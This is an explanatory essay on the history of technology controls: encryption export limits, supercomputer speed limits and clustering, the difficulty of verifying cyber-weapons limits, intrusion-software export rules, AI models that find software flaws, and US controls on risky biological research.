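Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies were not allowed to export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries as of June 1999. The industry sponsored the survey, and the count doesn't measure the products' quality or sales. But *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, by the law firm WilmerHale, also describes comparable foreign products as readily available, because most other industrialised countries had weaker controls. The American limit could therefore keep restricting American sellers long after foreign buyers were able to get similar products elsewhere.

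The administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Most customers abroad could now buy retail products with keys of any length, and programmers could post source code on the internet if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements as a government review before the first sale, reports afterwards, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armed forces. The DES machine, the lawsuit, foreign competition and an industry that wanted secure online shopping had all added to the pressure for change, but the timing does not show that any one of them was decisive.

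### Delay, and damage that lasted

The limits on key length did slow the spread of strong encryption. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to it. The campaign opposed the controls and had reason to stress their harm, but the cost of making two versions of a product explains how the controls could have had this effect. For much of the 1990s, foreigners who relied on the encryption in their American software had keys that an intelligence agency could break. Anyone with a strong reason to hide could download PGP, so the limits were least effective against the criminals and foreign agents whom officials cited to justify them.

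The export limits also left weak code behind. Besides the 40-bit limit, the rules set a 512-bit limit for the public-key methods that a browser and a website use to agree on a key. (Public keys are longer because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.) In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick some browsers and websites into using a 512-bit export key. The attacker could then break the key within hours on about $100 worth of rented computers. More than a quarter of secure web servers, including the one for the NSA's public website, still accepted such keys 15 years after the limit ended because their operators had never switched off the old option.

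The Logjam flaw, disclosed that May, exploited the export option in a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains. Many servers relied on the same published number, so after one week of calculation, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. By then the weakness no longer served any export policy, and it exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

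Governments still seek access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for online backups after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access.

### A speed limit for computers

Supercomputers looked far easier to control than software. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that only a few existed before the 1990s and that American firms had made almost all of them. Governments wanted to keep them from weapons designers, who use them to simulate nuclear explosions, but weather services and universities needed them too. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, agreed to coordinate their sales.

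The limit was a speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation. It starts with *R*, the number of additions or multiplications a processor can perform in a microsecond, and adjusts for *w*, the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + w/96)

A processor that handled 64-bit numbers got full credit for its speed, and one that handled 32-bit numbers got two-thirds. The exporter then combined the scores of all the processors in the machine. Anyone with the design could calculate the combined score before a sale, but it did not account for how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, and real performance could differ from it by a factor of two.

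In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for supercomputer exports. Western Europe and Japan could buy the machines freely, while Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others could buy almost none. Most of the argument was over the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced or issued | Limit in MTOPS | What needed a licence above it |
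|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers, as the rules then defined them |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in the third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Sales to any buyer in the third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |
| April 2006 | MTOPS abolished | A new measure applied |

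Until August 2000 military buyers in the third tier faced a lower limit, which began at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996.

Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary chips kept getting faster. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the reasoning for one increase. Manufacturers expected that by early 2001 they would sell large numbers of an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, so officials set the limit at 28,000. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 rule many of these computers would have needed a licence for export to a civilian laboratory in China.

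Some of the increases went further than the technology required. Much of the case for the 1996 change came from a Stanford University study that classed machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable, or soon to be so. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), GAO reported that it had found no evidence or analysis behind that judgement. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. Officials expected such servers to become common, relying on sales forecasts from an industry that wanted higher limits. IT World Canada later reported that GAO had surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a system.

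### Why clusters defeated the limit

The rule rated each computer separately, but customers had learned to join computers into clusters. Many scientific problems can be split into parts that separate processors work on at the same time. In a cluster, ordinary computers do this over a network, using software that divides the work and collects the results. Each computer and network card fell below the limit, so the builder needed no licence for any of them.

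Government advisers reported in May 1999 that computer clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president announced the following year. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". GAO published a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the rule was supposed to restrain.

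Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because they lacked a manufacturer's software and staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This meant more work for a weapons programme but did not stop it.

GAO collected a dozen ideas for fixing the export controls on computers. Officials could count processors instead of operations, or rate a machine by the most processors it could hold, so that a buyer could not get around the limit by adding processors later. Neither change would have stopped people from linking separate machines. Controls on fast network equipment came closer to addressing that, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics objected because other countries sold much of this equipment cheaply.

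In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which measures trillions of operations per second on decimal numbers. Critics had already complained that this would swap one measure of speed for another. Both are rates, unlike later compute thresholds for AI, which count the total number of operations in a training run.

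### Guards and security plans

The United States also tried to control how buyers used some machines after delivery. In the 1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. By October 1987 India had settled for a less powerful model than requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994, as Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray*.

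The security seems to have worked. A 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), described complaints in Indian newspapers that Indian engineers had asked to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on combat aircraft and missiles and had been unable to get access. Cray cited the reports as evidence that its safeguards were effective. The computer was a single valuable machine in a known building, with people there to watch who used it.

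Elsewhere the customer did most of the monitoring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms for third-tier buyers as they stood after the 2006 change. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Its security staff monitor the machine round the clock, inspect programs where necessary and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials may inspect on short notice and analyse any software that has run on the machine. CustomsMobile's copy of the rules shows that they still required such plans in August 2026.

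This gave inspectors a formal right to see how the computer was used, but they hardly exercised it. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said they might have checked usage logs in the past but no longer did. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's job.

The plans were also required only for computers above the speed limit, so when the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, machines below it no longer needed one. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes the sale of one such machine, which American officials first opposed because they could not enter the site. The sale could go ahead after the limit rose, although the site was still closed to them. Israel's refusal is an example of how inspection can expose secrets, since an inspector who checks the programs on a military computer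 also sees the military's work.

### What a visit could show

In 1997 American officials learned that seventeen computers had gone without licences to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and that another, made by Sun Microsystems, had gone to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. Congress responded that November with a law requiring the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a third-tier country.

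The visits could confirm a computer's location but seldom its use. Government laboratory experts told GAO in 1998 that a computer's use was easy to hide, and that the visiting officials lacked the computer training to detect such concealment. An expert could determine the use by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. The same machine can run weapons simulations and weather forecasts, and neither leaves anything for a visitor to see once the program has been erased.

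The inspectors' checklist, which GAO reproduced in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), therefore relied largely on indirect evidence. Officials recorded the machine's serial number and address, asked who could reach it over a network, and looked for signs of military ownership or security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks could expose a careless violator, but a civilian institute that ran a weapons calculation overnight would probably have passed.

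Commerce often could not check even where a computer was. In the law's first year, exporters shipped 390 computers that required a visit, and Commerce completed visits for 104. China received 191 of the computers and allowed one visit. It had refused all visits before June 1998, when it reached an agreement with Commerce, but the agreement did not cover computers that arrived without a certificate from the Chinese government. Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

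All 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two machines to a military user. Location checks are useful because they can reveal that a machine has gone to the wrong owner.

The officials GAO consulted in 2000 said remote monitoring, which might have replaced some visits, could not distinguish one application from another and needed the buyer's cooperation. They also warned that a buyer left alone with the device could tamper with it undetected.

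The government responded to some violations. A subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty over the Russian sales and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The Sun computer came back from Changsha. Russia refused to return the IBM machines, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre in the same closed city. Findings from routine checks had less effect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), which covers dual-use goods of all kinds, found that a company that failed a check could still obtain licences. Officials had checked only 428 of 7,680 licences for sensitive countries over three years, and three-quarters of the inspectors who answered GAO's survey said they lacked technical training in key technologies.

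### How much delay the speed limit bought

In 1998 the countries that most concerned the United States could not build computers as powerful as those they were unable to buy. GAO estimated that China's best confirmed machine ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, while Japanese makers were selling machines of 20,000 and above. An American official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000, and observers judged Russia to be three to ten years behind the West. Export controls were only part of the cause, since Russia's computer makers also lacked money and customers. Still, foreign suppliers had similar controls, so a buyer refused by an American company had few other sellers to turn to. Screening also had some effect. Of 101 proposed sales that American agencies objected to between February 1998 and March 1999, only 16 received a licence in that process.

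India agreed to buy a second Cray supercomputer, for a scientific institute in Bangalore, but pulled out in December 1992 after waiting two years while American officials argued over safeguards. By then its own engineers had built the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available processors. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray on order and that a Param cost about $350,000, against $10 million for the Cray. The comparison favors the Param because the Cray used an 11-year-old design. American officials later asked to test a Param but could not get access.

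Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, said India's effort "vindicates our policy", since the United States had at least not sold it the better machine. Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. Each was partly right, because India had spent years and money on something it could otherwise have bought, but it now had computers that no American could guard, inspect or switch off.

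The military value of the delay is harder to establish. GAO repeatedly criticised the government for never assessing what particular countries could do with faster computers. A 1998 Energy Department study began to do this. It concluded that personal computers were adequate for a first, simple nuclear weapon, and that faster machines would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because the quality of a simulation depends on the test data behind it. India and Pakistan had gathered such data when they tested weapons that May, and the study judged that they could now make better use of machines rated at only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. American companies could already sell computers of that speed to civilian buyers in both countries without a licence.

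## Cyber weapons: why no treaty limits them, 1998–2026

Cyber weapons are software that states use to break into, disrupt or damage computers. Nobody has found a way to measure them comparable to the key lengths and computer speeds that export officials could check. Russia brought the subject to the United Nations in 1998, and the talks since then have produced voluntary norms and, in 2026, a permanent forum, but no binding limit. Governments have made a little more progress in restricting particular uses of hacking tools, or the trade in them.

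### Why exploits have to stay secret

Most cyber weapons rely on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do things its maker never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability the program's maker doesn't yet know about. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, and the exploit fails on every computer where the patch is installed. For this reason, *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) calls a zero-day exploit a "one-shot weapon".

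American and Israeli agencies wrote Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The program used four zero-days, or flaws with no patch yet, in Windows. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) reports that it made the plant's centrifuges spin out of control and destroyed more than 1,000 of them in 2010. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet that June, and Microsoft had patched all four flaws by the end of the year.

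Unlike a missile, an exploit could lose its usefulness once inspected, because the inspector learns which flaw to repair in their own country's computers. The inspector could also copy the code. The NSA lost control of a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, which an anonymous group published in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In May a program called WannaCry used the exploit to lock more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

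### From a Russian proposal to a permanent forum

The General Assembly adopted Russia's first resolution on information security in December 1998, without a vote. The resolution mainly invited states to submit their views. Russia wanted binding rules, and in 2011 it proposed a code of conduct together with China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Under the code, states would have promised not to use information technology for hostile acts or aggression. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the proposal started a debate about a treaty but led some to question Russia's motives.

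The governments disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. The United States and European states wanted to prevent damage to computers and networks. Russia and China also wanted to control what information reached their citizens. Litwak and King quote a definition from the two countries' regional security group that refers to "mass psychological brainwashing". A treaty on those terms could have authorised censorship. The United States also had an advantage to protect. In September 2015 Barack Obama called for an international framework for cyberspace, but added that "we're still the best at this" and that many countries would have problems if Americans went on the offensive.

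The UN assigned the subject to small groups of government experts, which held six rounds of talks from 2004. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 the next group, which included Russian, Chinese and American experts, recommended voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts.

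On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on its members to follow these norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but Russia denies responsibility. Because the norms were voluntary, they provided no procedure for deciding who was responsible or what should happen next.

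The next group broke up in 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how international law limits a state's response to an attack. From 2019 the UN ran two processes: an expert group, which the United States favoured, and a working group open to all states, which Russia had proposed. Both reported in 2021 and kept the 2015 norms. A second working group then met until July 2025, when its members agreed by consensus to set up a permanent body, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes.

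The new body, the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles that each end with a review conference, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). It has no inspectors. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* found it unclear what the body would do after its organisational session in March 2026. At the first full session that July, the Russian delegation again asked for legally binding agreements (NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026)). The mechanism's thematic groups are scheduled to meet for the first time on 7–11 December, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026. Most governments have therefore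 not said publicly what they think the existing rules forbid.

### The case that verification is impossible

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, argue that neither of the usual ways to check a treaty would work. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. That access would show them where the networks were weak, and it might itself be the kind of intrusion the treaty was meant to stop.

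The alternative is to monitor from a distance. A satellite can photograph a missile base from orbit, but seeing inside a government network usually requires breaking in. A government that discovers the break-in cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so monitoring could itself start a conflict.

Borghard and Lonergan also doubt that states could agree on what to count. A program can be copied without limit, and many exploits work only against one kind of target, so the number of programs a state holds is a poor measure of its strength. Punishing an attacker would also be difficult, because a victim may discover an attack long after it happened and must then convince others of who did it.

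Specialists broadly doubt that limits on cyber weapons can be verified. *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) combined a review of earlier research with expert interviews. In Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, Pleil says that the experts "do not see any chance for verification mechanisms", mainly because checks would have to be so intrusive, and recommends banning certain actions instead. The interviews record informed opinion and do not test any method. The researchers also found a lack of political will, which better verification would not fix, because governments are still discovering how useful cyber tools are to them.

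### The nuclear precedent

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) points out that nuclear arms control looked just as hopeless in 1945. The first American plan, in 1946, would have put uranium mining and processing under an international authority because its drafters saw no other way to detect cheating, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Scientists then built better sensors, and in 1958 American and Soviet experts worked out how inspectors could use seismographs to decide where to look. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, under water and in space, which the United States believed it could detect, but excluded underground tests, which it could not.

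That history is a good reason not to treat today's methods as final. But engineers had a signal to detect from the beginning, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles. An exploit stored on a disk gives off no signal. The better lesson from 1963 is to limit only what others can detect, which for cyber weapons means limiting attacks, which leave traces on the victim's computers, rather than stockpiles.

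Some advocates of a cyberwar convention would ban certain uses of cyber weapons, such as attacks on civilian targets or first strikes, but not their possession. An international body would collect evidence from victims and work out who was responsible, much as the nuclear test-ban organisation shares sensor data with states that could not gather it themselves. Inspectors would not need to enter the suspect's networks, and investigators could take their time because a cyberattack rarely destroys the victim's ability to respond.

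This answers much of Borghard and Lonergan's argument about inspection, but secrecy is still a problem when a victim has to prove its case. In 2015 American officials privately blamed China for stealing the personal records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. Litwak and King report that the officials would not say so publicly, apparently because doing so would have meant disclosing US spying capabilities. An international body would depend on governments for some of its best evidence, and they would often withhold it.

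### What engineers could measure or compare

Two of the researchers behind the interviews, Reinhold and Reuter, have nevertheless looked for things a treaty could check. *Verification in Cyberspace* (2024) starts with what an observer could measure from outside a military computing centre: its electricity use, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and number of maintenance staff. A sudden increase might reveal a new cyber unit. Closer monitoring would record where data went and when, and whether the centre used anonymity services or exploits for known flaws. To stop the operator from altering the records later, each entry would carry a cryptographic signature that depended on the entries before it.

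Companies already use much of the equipment to protect their own networks. However, electricity use indicates little about a small team that writes exploits, and the team could attack from rented computers in another country. Monitoring also cannot directly detect a zero-day exploit, although investigators could search stored records once someone had identified the flaw. Reinhold and Reuter also warn that a fixed limit on electricity would permit much more computing after a few years, the same problem that forced American officials to keep raising their speed limit for exported computers.

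A second proposal addresses the secrecy of stockpiles. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states find out which vulnerabilities they have in common. Each state describes a vulnerability by the type of mistake, the affected product and the faulty function, and software converts the description into a fixed-length code. The states' computers compare these codes using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result from inputs that stay hidden. Each state learns which of its own vulnerabilities at least one other state also holds, but not which state that is, and it learns nothing about vulnerabilities it does not hold.

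A vulnerability that a rival also knows is less useful as a weapon and more dangerous to leave unrepaired, so states would have a reason to report it to the software's maker. The researchers timed a calculation as large as the one five states would need to compare up to 500 vulnerabilities each. It took about 31 minutes on five servers. They estimate about eight hours for 15 states with up to 1,000 each.

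ExTRUST may miss a match if two states describe the same flaw differently. More fundamentally, each state chooses which flaws to enter. ExTRUST protects the states' secrets but does not detect what they leave out, so it lacks the certain detection that Coe and Vaynman's proof assumes. It could reduce stockpiles that governments were willing to reduce, but it could not verify a ban.

ExTRUST might not reduce stockpiles of zero-days by much. According to a RAND study that Reinhold and Reuter cite, other people find and publish only about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. That figure leaves out flaws that a second government has found and kept secret, which are the ones ExTRUST would look for.

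### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their export control list. Several European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, and Britain and France wanted to restrict the trade. The definition covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it carries out instructions from outside.

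The controls applied to products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The drafters hoped this would cover a spyware seller's control system without covering a victim's infected phone, which also contains intrusion software.

The US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that the rules would restrict ordinary defensive work. Someone who finds a vulnerability often has to show the software's maker how to exploit it, and if the maker is abroad, that explanation could be a controlled export. Companies also test their own networks with attack tools and share samples of malicious code between offices. Google said it might need thousands or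 even tens of thousands of licences.

The department had not meant to control the reporting of flaws, but its draft was broad enough to do so. After more than 250 public comments, most of them critical, it dropped the draft, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members for changes. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control". The final American rules took effect in March 2022. They let companies export most such products to most private customers without a licence, but kept tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

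The revised text separates attack from defence largely by purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. This distinction can work in export control because a licensing officer can ask who the customer is. But each member state decides for itself which sales to allow. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to sell to dozens of countries. It withdrew the licence in 2016, after an intruder published the company's internal files, which included records of sales to Sudan.

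### The pledge on commercial theft

The most informative test of a limit on behaviour began on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give companies a commercial advantage. The pledge still allowed ordinary espionage, so the theft of the personnel records would not have broken it. The same break-in at an aircraft manufacturer could be permitted or forbidden, depending on whether the stolen designs went to an air force or to a competitor.

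Checking the pledge required no inspectors in China, because the evidence was on the computers of American companies. In June 2016 the security company FireEye published monthly counts of intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But in October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, had reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement.

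The fall in FireEye's figures was large, but it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. At the time, Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control of their hacking units, and an anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. The United States also charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. The pledge may have reinforced a decline that these pressures had started.

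Some of the apparent decline may also have been due to better concealment. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so it could not tell whether there were fewer attacks or whether more went undetected. It warned that the remaining groups might have become more careful. Chinese hacking later shifted from the army towards the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch.

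By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November that Chinese activity had gone well beyond what it allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two men with working for the ministry in a hacking campaign that reached companies through the firms managing their computer systems. China denied the accusations.

As with the Russian cruise missile, the United States believed it had detected a violation, but its response was too weak to give China much reason to stop. The accused were in China, where the United States could not arrest them. The United States cited cyber theft as one of several reasons for its 2018 tariffs, but it did not offer to lift them if China kept the pledge. The two governments had set up ministerial talks to review how each handled the other's requests for help, but no one had authority to rule on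 a violation.

### The market for commercial hacking tools

Governments that cannot write their own exploits can buy them. The best-known seller is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone without its owner doing anything. In February 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, talks among governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups about this market. More than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice in Paris in April 2025. They agreed to use such tools lawfully and under supervision, to control exports, and to consider a seller's record before buying from it.

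The process concentrates on sellers, which have offices, bank accounts and customers, and avoids the question of who holds which exploit. A government that signs can refuse to buy from a company or deny it an export licence, as the United States did in November 2021 when it restricted NSO's access to American technology. However, the code is not binding, and no one inspects the governments that support it. Israel, Russia and China did not sign the founding declaration of 2024. Many signatories are customers themselves, which gives them influence over the sellers but also a reason not to restrict them too much.

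### When a model can find the flaws

All these schemes treat exploits as scarce, because finding a serious flaw and writing code to use it has normally taken skilled people weeks or months. AI models have made this work much faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

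Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI also began verifying security specialists' identities before giving them models with fewer restrictions on hacking work.

A state with an AI model that can find software flaws can replace an exploit soon after losing it, so a limit on stockpiles would achieve even less than before. Existing stockpiles should also lose value faster as defenders find and patch the same flaws. Controlling access to the model is more practical. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can choose its customers and record what they ask for, whereas nobody outside a spy agency can see which exploits it holds. But attackers and defenders both start by asking the model to find a flaw, so the developer has to judge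 the customer as well as the request.

This control depends on keeping the model secure. Later in April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's system. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without an account or leaving records at the company. If another developer published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough computing power could run it that way, and nobody could recall the copies, just as officials could not recall PGP. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, its rules apply only to its own customers, and a government that trains its own model can search for vulnerabilities without asking anyone.

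## Controls on biological research and DNA orders, 2011–2026

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs held for hostile purposes, but peaceful research can also help someone build a weapon. A scientist may study what makes a virus spread in order to prepare a vaccine, and a defence laboratory may run the same experiment to learn what soldiers need protection from. An attacker could use either result. These experiments produce knowledge, which can't be destroyed like a missile. Officials can step in before an experiment, when nobody knows what it will show, or before publication, when colleagues may already have heard the result. The US government has tried both since 2011, mostly by attaching conditions to research grants. Checks can also take place at companies that make DNA to order, because many experiments need their products.

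### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the work, and no federal rule required a review for possible misuse before it began.

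That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no power over the journals. Its plan also required a system for passing the missing details to the researchers and health officials who could use them, and none existed. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because there was no such system. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

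The Dutch government had more legal power than the American board. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence. A refusal would have come late anyway, because Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September 2011. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed among themselves to pause such experiments. Nobody monitored the pause, but as far as anyone knows they kept to it for a year.

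### Conditions on research money

The first American policy on such research followed in March 2012. It required federal agencies to check whether the projects they funded involved any of seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous germs and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for reviewing their own projects first.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH applied the pause to 21 projects and later exempted ten. NIH could enforce the pause by withholding money, but the government could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

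NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services, set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they were funded. The panel saw only the projects that funding agencies chose to send it, a handful in its first five years.

An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, shows how little a funder could see of the research it paid for. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH judged that the work fell outside the pause, but told EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. NIH then asked for the institute's original records and never received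 them. In 2023 the department barred the institute from American funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years. Both penalties came years after the experiments.

Some American rules do apply regardless of who funds the research. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory needs government authorisation to hold any pathogen or toxin on a list of dangerous agents, and inspectors can visit it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, by Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), notes that the list includes some viral genomes as well as the viruses themselves. Inspectors have something physical to look for because the programme controls possession of materials, but it does not cover knowledge of how to alter a virus.

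### The order of May 2025

A broader research policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order required a replacement policy within 120 days, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days after Trump signed the order.

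Forty projects suspended during 2025 were to stay suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for experiments that seek, or run a substantial risk of, any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. The ban applies only if the results could seriously harm society. Projects that might produce such results go to a new review board.

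Most checks start with the lead researcher, who states in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions. An official at the institution certifies the statement, and the funding agency reviews it. Each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. An institution can lose its current grants and up to five years of new ones over a false statement. These penalties give researchers a strong reason to be careful. But the audits cover paperwork, so an auditor who can find a misclassified proposal would still have trouble finding an experiment that nobody wrote down.

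Institutions that take federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. NIH's separate laboratory safety rules apply only at institutions it supports. A draft that NIH (2026) summarised in August would extend them to naturally occurring germs that cause human disease, but not to other institutions. The July policy also exempts most purely computational research, including the development of software that designs biological agents.

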